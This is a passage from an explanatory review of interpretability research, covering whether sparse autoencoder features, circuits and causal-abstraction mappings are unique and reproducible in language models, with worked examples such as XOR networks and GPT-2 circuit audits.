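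In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many interference weights were as large as real ones, so researchers could not remove the interference just by ignoring small weights. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a similar mixture in a small language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. Both definitions also become impractical for large models, because a billion features in each of two layers would have $10^{18}$ connections between them. Olah and colleagues tried tests that need less computation, such as how often a weight has any effect, and found them promising when the aim is to keep the most important weights.

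Olah and colleagues think this problem may determine whether a global analysis of a model is possible, one that explains its behaviour on all inputs. Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid much of the difficulty because they explain one output at a time, and only a few features are active on any one input. A global explanation has to deal with every connection. Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced and ask readers to treat all their claims as preliminary.

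Interference weights affect the output, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. An explanation that leaves out these weights describes an idealised network, and the real one may behave differently on those inputs.

### One feature or two

So far, the true features have been known and the only difficulty was reading them accurately. It can also be unclear which directions belong on the list. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a fourth that is the sum of the second and third:

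$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_4 = d_2 + d_3 = (-1, 0).$$

An activation at $(-1, 0)$ could mean that the fourth feature is active with strength 1, or that the second and third are both active with strength 1. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, but the standard SAE loss is lower for the single feature because its sparsity penalty is half as large. This is true even if the network computed the second and third features separately and no later layer uses their combination.

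The result also depends on rules researchers choose before training. The fourth direction is the exact opposite of the first, so an SAE that allows negative strengths can represent the activation as −1 times the first feature and does not need a fourth entry. If the SAE forbids negative strengths and can include only the first three directions, the sparsest code uses the second and third.

Activations alone don't determine which description is right. Researchers would have to look at the surrounding computation, for example to see whether different components wrote $d_2$ and $d_3$, or whether a later layer responds to one without the other.

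### When a sparse code is unique

Mathematicians have studied when sparse codes are unique, partly in order to reconstruct signals from a few measurements. One simple condition uses $\mu$, the largest overlap between any two directions. If $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, two different codes with at most $k$ active entries each cannot rebuild the same activation. Such codes differ in at most $2k$ entries, so if they did rebuild the same activation, a sum of at most $2k$ directions with nonzero weights would equal zero, which the condition rules out.

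This condition is too strict to help with most SAEs. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the typical overlap from the Welch bound, so $\mu$ is at least 0.035 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), this minimum is possible only when every pair overlaps equally. The condition therefore can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 14 active entries, but researchers often train SAEs with 32 to 64.

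A code with more active entries may still be unique, because most groups of directions don't combine in the worst possible way. The restricted isometry property expresses this more precisely. It requires that a dictionary $D$ roughly preserve the length of every sparse code $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2.$$

If this holds with $\delta < 1$ for all codes with up to $2k$ active entries, every code with up to $k$ active entries is unique. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, $D$ would map their non-zero difference to zero, which contradicts the left-hand inequality. The four directions in the plane fail this condition because $D$ maps the non-zero code $(0, 1, 1, -1)$ to $d_2 + d_3 - d_4 = 0$.

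Checking this property directly is infeasible for a real dictionary, because there are more than $10^{96}$ ways to choose even 40 entries from 4,096.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that codes can be ambiguous even if every training run produces the same dictionary. The proof uses a dictionary with two pairs of directions in one plane, for example $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ together with $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first pair and also about 0.75 times the sum of the second. Both codes have two active entries, so the TopK constraint, which limits only the number of active entries, doesn't distinguish between them. For any encoder that works with this dictionary, there is another that reconstructs equally well but produces different codes. The result, which the paper calls an impossibility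 theorem, shows only that some dictionaries have this defect.

They also prove that the dictionaries and codes of two SAEs agree approximately, up to the order and sign of the entries, if both SAEs meet three conditions. The first is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which has to hold only for groups of entries that occur in the data, specifically the entries active on either of two independent inputs. The SAEs must also reconstruct almost every input to within a small error, and their active entries must occur in varied combinations and strengths. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues later checked the proof with software, found that one assumption was too weak, and replaced it.

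The theorem is about whether two SAEs agree. As Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that either SAE has found the features the network uses, or that the two SAEs would still agree on a different kind of data. They regard agreement as a minimum requirement, because if there is one true list, two SAEs that give different lists can't both be right.

Nelson and colleagues then modified the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty on overlap between entries that are likely to be active together, and had the encoder refine its code over five rounds instead of computing it in one. They trained each version several times and matched entries across runs. For pairs of runs, the table shows the number of entries active in both as a percentage of those active in either. Each artificial data point is a sum of 40 out of 4,096 random directions in 768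 dimensions. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and DINOv2 is an image model.

| Version of the SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 11.3% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
| With negative strengths | 48.7% | 63.1% | 52.4% |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 48.7% | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| With all three changes | 99.7% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

On the artificial data, the full version gives nearly the same codes every time. On both real models, it is less consistent than the standard SAE, even though it reconstructs the activations better. For Pythia, allowing negative strengths is the only change that clearly helps. Nelson and colleagues think most of the remaining disagreement arises because training settles on different solutions, though their dictionaries may also be too small. In either case, success on random directions does not reliably predict results on real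 activations.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether SAEs learn a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. The order of an SAE's entries is arbitrary, so they matched the entries of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder directions and the decoder directions. An entry counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

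Two SAEs with about 33,000 entries, trained on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their entries. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent. Additional runs still produced new features. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched entries are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other run responds to fragments of longer words. A single run therefore misses meaningful features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss's many local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve.

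Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual entries reappear across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries and 64 active at a time, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each entry, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an entry whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but few entries were close to that average. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them, and about a tenth in 5 per cent or fewer.

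The figures of 30 and 75 per cent come from experiments too different to show that GPT-2 has a more definite set of features than Llama. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule, which requires the encoder directions to match as well as the decoder directions. The Llama SAEs are also eight times larger, and Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction falls as SAEs get bigger. One experiment used the output of an MLP layer, and the other used the residual stream. The method of pairing matters much less, since both groups compared one-to-one matching with taking the nearest entry and the results hardly changed.

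The type of SAE also affects how unique the features appear to be. In one comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues counted an entry as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs. By this measure, 81 per cent of entries were stable in SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty, compared with 52 per cent in TopK SAEs with about the same number of active entries. However, the standard SAEs explained less of the variance, 83 per cent compared with 89. More training helps, but about 8 per cent of a TopK SAE's entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

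High stability doesn't prove that the features are correct. In the plane, the standard penalty favours $d_4$ on every run, so the SAEs could all learn the same combined feature even if the network never uses it as a unit.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

People often take a clear description of an SAE entry as a sign that the network has learned the corresponding feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model described each entry based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new texts were the ones that activated the entry.

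The descriptions often scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

A possible reason is that text is already sparse. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are active. Multiplying by a random matrix $M$ gives $Mx = (MD)z$, which is a sum of the same features along new directions. An SAE can find these features even though the network is untrained. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

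The entries did differ in the range of words they responded to. In the trained models, this range was wider in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, most entries responded to only one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore argue only that a high average score for the descriptions isn't enough to show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, and not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

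Reproducibility is a better test here than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although many descriptions still scored highly. Since both versions of GPT-2 processed text, the stable entries in the trained model can't be just a by-product of the text. They probably reflect something GPT-2 learned.

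### Larger and smaller dictionaries

If the instability came only from unlucky training runs, a large enough dictionary might still settle on the true list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be split into simpler ones). They compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

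One method, called stitching, moves entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An entry that improves the reconstruction contains information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it repeats information the smaller SAE already covered, which the combined SAE then counts twice. Entries with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. In the SAE with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-entry SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and the reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size.

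The rest of the larger dictionary mostly covered the same information with different entries. Some were narrower versions of a single earlier entry, which fits the idea that larger SAEs reveal finer detail. Others resembled several earlier entries, as if the larger SAE had combined them. The sparsity penalty favours such combinations in Smith's example of coloured shapes.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions that make up a large SAE's dictionary. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The entry for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The simpler directions also resembled the entries of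 an ordinary 3,072-entry SAE.

These results are good evidence that the entries of large SAEs are often not atomic, but they don't show that the simpler parts are the true features. The second SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave out a good deal of "Einstein". A network might also need a concept of Einstein separate from its concepts of a scientist and of Germany. Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical features exist. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which is enough for a pragmatist but means giving up on finding a single correct list.

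### Subspaces and features with several dimensions

Gerasimov and colleagues found more order among the unstable entries than their low reappearance rates suggest, though each entry matters little on its own. Unstable entries are active less often than stable ones, and many respond to spelling, for example to words that begin with "Tor". Removing a group of them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable entries.

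As a group, however, the unstable entries tend to lie in the same part of the activation space in every run. The main directions that summarise one SAE's unstable entries summarise another's nearly as well, which suggests that different runs often describe the same region with different sets of directions. That region is still large, since by one measure the unstable entries spread over the equivalent of about 60 per cent of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for an equal number of stable entries.

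An artificial test supports this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features in general directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Entries for the other 20 reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, but the SAEs still agreed on the shared plane more than chance can explain. Crowding features into a small subspace is therefore enough to make them unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that crowding explains every unstable feature in real models.

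Some features may have more than one dimension. Leask and colleagues mention work by Engels and colleagues (2024) on a group of SAE entries for GPT-2 that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane. One dictionary could have a separate entry for each day. Another that allows negative strengths could describe every day exactly using two perpendicular directions, and rotating those two directions would give a third dictionary that is just as accurate. All three give the same plane and the same order of days around the circle.

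The computation may depend on the order of the days of the week. If the days are represented in order around a circle, a network could find the day three days after any other by rotating the activation about 154 degrees. A list of seven unrelated features would not show this circular arrangement.

Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that a concept with several dimensions can have many valid sets of SAE entries, so disagreement between runs is expected. Nelson and colleagues similarly describe the activations as lying on a curved surface, which an SAE approximates with flat patches. A larger dictionary could use more and smaller patches, which might be one reason why larger SAEs keep producing new entries.

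Treating subspaces as the basic units would remove some of this ambiguity. Researchers could compare the planes that different SAEs find for the days of the week without matching the directions within them. But they would still have to decide which directions belong to the same subspace. The plane for the days of the week might be part of a larger subspace for dates, and choosing between the two resembles choosing between "Einstein" and its parts.

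The evidence so far suggests that some features and some subspaces are unique, but not the whole list. When sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the same type and size are trained repeatedly, many features reappear in almost every run, and some of the others fall within a subspace that recurs across runs. The rest change with the SAE's size, sparsity rule or seed. Someone who finds a feature related to deception can therefore train more SAEs to see whether it reappears.

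## How many circuits and algorithms fit the same behaviour

Even if researchers agreed on a model's features, they would still have to work out how the features combine to produce a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues divide the methods into two strategies. Researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or they can propose an algorithm and then look for where the network runs it. Each strategy has a standard test, and several incompatible explanations can pass it.

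### Testing a circuit and testing an algorithm

The test for a circuit is its circuit error. Let $g(x)$ be the network's answer to an input $x$, and $S(x)$ the answer when only the circuit is working. Over a set $X$ of inputs,

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A circuit with zero error gives the network's answer on every input in the set.

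Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. It has four hidden neurons, and its answer is 1 if $y$ is above 0.5:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1),$$

$$y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4.$$

The circuit of $h_1$ and $h_2$ alone gives $y = 1$ when the inputs differ and $y = 0$ when they match, so its error is zero. The circuit of $h_3$ and $h_4$ alone does the same. These circuits share no neurons and suggest different algorithms. One computes "$a$ and not $b$, or $b$ and not $a$", and the other computes "$a$ or $b$, but not both".

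Researchers who start from an algorithm use causal abstraction, a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on both have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same values as running the altered algorithm.

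The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, in which the experimenter runs the network on a source input $s$, records the value of one part, and then runs the network on a base input $b$ with that part set to the recorded value. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs $(b, s)$ for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after corresponding interchanges in both.

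Suppose the proposed algorithm is "$P$ or $Q$", where $P$ means "$a$ and not $b$" and $Q$ means "$b$ and not $a$", and $P$ is located at $h_1$. With base $(0,0)$ and source $(1,0)$, both the algorithm and the network change their answer to 1. With base $(1,0)$ and source $(0,0)$, the algorithm's answer changes to 0, but the network still answers 1 because $h_3$ keeps $y$ at 1. This mismatch occurs for three of the 16 pairs, so the IIA is 13/16, or 81 per cent. A circuit with zero error can therefore fail the intervention test if another part of the network backs it up.

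### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to run every circuit by itself and keep those with zero error. They then listed the logic gates that matched the activations of each neuron in those circuits.

One network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Méloux and colleagues also looked for two candidate algorithms in the same network and found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100 per cent, not counting any that another perfect mapping already covered. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that such mappings are not unique in general.

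A circuit with 24 interpretations, from another of their XOR networks, shows how these counts arise. One of its neurons can be read as a NAND gate, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, or as a NOR gate, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lowest when both are 1, and in between otherwise. It is a NAND gate if the cut-off between 0 and 1 is set below the middle level, and a NOR gate if it is set above.

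Other interpretations of this circuit differ only in the output gate. If $p$ and $q$ are the neurons in the last hidden layer, the output gate could be "not $p$" or "$q$ and not $p$". These gates give different outputs only when $p$ and $q$ are both 0, and no input produces that combination.

So the count somewhat overstates the conflict. The neuron's three levels carry the values of both gates, and an experimenter could choose between the output gates by forcing $p$ and $q$ to 0. Méloux and colleagues still count these interpretations as incompatible because each describes different steps between input and output.

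When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing, and the circuit search missed some circuits because it covered only the sparser ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one either.

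Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of logic gates computed at once rose from one to four. Beyond four there was no clear change. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, since a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for each one.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST image collection. Its early layers had 128 neurons each, but its last layers were narrow enough to search and contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the early layers can continue into any of these, so if the whole network has a perfect circuit, it has at least 3,209.

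These experiments show that the standard tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, since one counterexample is enough to disprove such a guarantee. They don't show how many explanations fit a language model's behaviour. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so it rules out few rival explanations. A language model has to handle a vast range of text, which should rule out more, but it also has far more parts from which to build rival circuits. Size and extra tasks have opposite effects on the number of explanations, and nobody can extrapolate from six neurons to billions of weights. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

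### When any algorithm fits any network

The algorithm-first strategy becomes less informative as the mappings become more flexible. Researchers rarely expect a variable to occupy a few particular neurons, so they first apply an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that gives the activation new coordinates. They exchange some of the new coordinates between source and base, then convert back with $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search learns $\phi$ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

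A change of coordinates can turn one algorithm into another. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that takes four binary inputs and computes whether $a_1 = a_2$ and $a_3 = a_4$ are both true or both false. One version stores the answer to each comparison and then compares the answers. Another stores $d_1$, the answer to $a_1 = a_2$, and $d_2$, the final result. Since $a_3 = a_4$ exactly when $d_1 = d_2$, replacing $d_2$ with the answer to $d_1 = d_2$ converts the second version into the first.

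Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer has a different activation for each input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
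- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. Since each input has its own activation, $\phi$ can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables and write them into the new coordinates. After an exchange, $\phi^{-1}$ can look up the algorithm's answer and return an activation that makes the network give the same answer. The network needn't implement the algorithm, because $\phi$ already does.

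The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely have a different activation for each input, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, because a language model's last matrix may make some tokens impossible to produce, but this seems rare in practice.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that a network doesn't need to solve a task to be aligned with an algorithm for it. They used indirect object identification, in which a text introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They aligned it with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights. With an eight-layer neural network as $\phi$, IIA was nearly perfect throughout the largest model's training and even before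 it, when the weights were random. The model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. When $\phi$ was linear, IIA followed the model's performance more closely and came near 100 per cent only after full training.

Researchers who use a linear map may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but with a flexible map they can find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between. They compare the problem to an older, unresolved debate about probes, since a complex enough probe can also learn to compute the answer on its own.

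One reply is to test whether the map generalises. When Sutter and colleagues trained $\phi$ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low. This suggests the map had memorised names instead of capturing a mechanism. But the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks, so an ordinary held-out test is too weak to detect this.

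Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a brain or any other physical system to run a computation. Triviality arguments convinced many philosophers that the mere existence of a mapping isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues think researchers should ask which mappings to allow, and that generalisation and prediction should guide the answer. This doesn't yet give researchers a rule for choosing $\phi$.

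Allowing only linear maps blocks the general proof, but it doesn't remove every false alignment. Suppose one coordinate of an activation records the gender of a sentence's subject, as −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine, and no later layer reads it. Another coordinate controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive ones for "are". The activation is $(-2, -1)$ for "the man next to the counter" and $(2, -1)$ for "the woman next to the counter", so the network continues both with "is". Now take the direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, halfway between the two axes, and give the first sentence the second one's component along $u$:

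$$(-2,-1) + \big(u \cdot (4, 0)\big)\,u = (-2,-1) + (2,2) = (0, 1).$$

The verb coordinate is now positive, so the network writes "are". The intervention makes it look as if a feminine subject causes a plural verb, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature (*Parasite Features*, 2026). In this simple case, running the network without the intervention would expose the mistake. But they also found parasite features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

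### How much the analyst's choices matter

Researchers can't find every circuit in a language model, but they can measure how much the circuit they find depends on their method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) does this with the EU's AI Act in mind, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. If a provider used a circuit as evidence, a second competent analyst with the same tool should reach a compatible conclusion.

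Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and published the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The plan varied seven choices:

- the discovery method
- the way of disabling connections
- the altered inputs that supply replacement values
- the measure of a circuit's quality
- the threshold that sets its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

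Every option came from a published implementation. One discovery method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 (52.3 per cent) produced no circuit that met the threshold, so 7,561 remained.

Mahale discarded 0.3 per cent of the combinations that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit harms performance, but 77.9 per cent of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52 per cent of the remaining combinations instead of the planned 25, and the overall results depend partly on this imbalance.

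A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give claim $c$, the chance that two different combinations give different claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

This flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1 per cent of the combinations), and the second most common was a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5 per cent). An auditor who received both claims would have contradictory accounts of where GPT-2 solves the task.

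Mahale proposes that a claim should count as "filable" only if the share of combinations that support the most common claim, $\pi^*$, satisfies

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the level of disagreement that a regulator will tolerate. Even with $\alpha = 0.2$, the claim would need 80 per cent, about twice what it had. The criterion doesn't require a regulator to decide which settings are best, but that is also a weakness. Adding poor settings to the list lowers $\pi^*$, and analysts who all make the same mistake would raise it.

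None of the seven choices explains the instability on its own. Fixing the most influential one, the quality measure, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent. Circuit size matters more. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the rate fell to 27.1 per cent.

That figure averages over smaller and larger circuits, which give very different results. If the claim keeps its size term, the rate of disagreement between circuits with equal numbers of edges is almost the same, 27.5 per cent. But it is between 34 and 58 per cent at every size up to 2,000 edges and zero at 5,000 and 10,000. The agreement among the largest circuits is not very informative, because random circuits of those sizes also all give the same claim. Circuits that large touch every component of the model, so they don't single out a particular location.

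Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones of matching sizes. The random circuits were more consistent overall, with a lower flip rate of 67.7 per cent, but only because the large ones all lead to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more consistent, with a flip rate of 27.5 per cent compared with 42.3 per cent for the random ones. The discovery methods therefore find something real about GPT-2, but not enough to determine where the computation happens.

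These findings cover one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but has not run it. A larger model has more layers and components for the analysts to disagree about, but it is unclear whether they would.

### Whether the rivals are really different

The main objection to these counts is that different circuits may describe the same mechanism. If two circuits differ only in edges that hardly matter, finding both is not worrying. Someone who only wants correct predictions could use either.

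Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, all for the same copying task. The model reads a list of unrelated words, then the beginning of the list again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time. They deliberately varied only how common the words were. Overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 37 per cent for circuits from words of different frequency and only 39 per cent for circuits from words of the same frequency. So most of the variation between circuits appeared even when word frequency stayed the same.

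The circuits nevertheless worked in much the same way. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Edges that appeared for only one group improved performance on the other groups almost as much as on their own group (97 per cent as much in the largest model). Only 1 to 2 per cent of these single-group edges appeared in all three extractions. To check that their tests could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished them.

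Equal performance does not prove that two circuits run the same algorithm. In the XOR example, the circuit of $h_1$ and $h_2$ agrees with that of $h_3$ and $h_4$ on every input. The Pythia circuits share a core, which makes a common mechanism much more likely, and swapping internal activations between frequency groups supported the same conclusion. But these circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the experiment could miss differences between the features inside a component.

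Mahale tested the objection on GPT-2 by checking which examples each circuit got right. If two circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. On average, pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement $p_e$ that we would expect if the circuits' mistakes were unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.603 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.015.$$

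A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different descriptions of the same mechanism.

This is good evidence that the 7,561 combinations don't all describe the same mechanism, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many equally good explanations. About a third of the circuits have only ten edges, and circuits of that size are right about 51 per cent of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. They explain so little that their disagreement is unsurprising. Kappa also stays below 0.05 among the largest circuits, which are right about 95 per cent of the time, but there it depends on a few mistakes. Two circuits could share the main mechanism and still fail on different rare examples.

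The two studies can both be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one discovery method in their main experiment and tuned it to find circuits that performed well, whereas Mahale varied the method and kept many circuits that performed badly. Much of the variation within one well-tuned method may be harmless, even if changing the method can change the explanation. The models and tasks also differed, so a direct test would need to compare several methods on the same task and keep only circuits that reproduce the behaviour well.

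How strictly researchers test a circuit also affects whether they notice a difference. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend testing only the selected connections, running the discovery method repeatedly, and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

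## Whether one list of features holds in every context

An account of a circuit is useful on new text only if its parts mean the same thing there. Using an SAE assumes this, because it applies one dictionary to every activation in a layer, whether the activation comes from the first word of a recipe or the last line of a long program. Even with frozen weights, a single list of features could fail because some contexts need directions that it lacks, or because a direction on it means different things in different contexts.

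### What an autoencoder assumes about time

The standard SAE loss adds up one term for each position $t$ in a text, and no term connects two positions:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t - D z_t\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_t\rVert_1\Big).$$

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this implies about probability. Minimising $L$ amounts to finding the most probable codes for the given activations, on the assumption that codes come from the distribution

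$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t \lVert z_t\rVert_1\Big) = \prod_t \exp\big(-\lambda\lVert z_t\rVert_1\big).$$

A distribution that splits into one factor per position treats the positions as independent. Since every factor is the same, the number of active features has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. The proof also covers other common types of SAE, including TopK and BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes only the average number of active entries.

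Suppose a feature for cooking is active with strength 1 at two neighbouring words. The sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. The penalty is the same if a feature for law is active at the second word instead, also with strength 1, so the loss does not reward staying on the subject.

Trained SAEs can still produce codes that persist over time, because neighbouring activations that share a component can share an entry. The assumption matters most when several codes fit about equally well, because the loss then does not favour the one that continues from the previous word.

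Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE that allows too few active entries breaks up continuous structure. Suppose activations near some point vary in $m$ independent directions, but the SAE allows only $K < m$ active entries. Any fixed set of $K$ entries can reconstruct only a $K$-dimensional region, so an accurate SAE has to switch between sets even for activations that are close together. For example, if activations fill part of a plane and $K = 1$, each entry covers only a line. A slight change in an activation's direction can then change which entry is active, even though nothing abrupt happened in the model.

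### How activations change along a text

To test the assumptions, Lubana and colleagues measured activations from two language models and compared them with an artificial signal whose statistics stay constant over time. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent values needed to describe them. This dimension rose steadily with position in the text but stayed nearly constant for the artificial signal. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart also depended on their position in the text.

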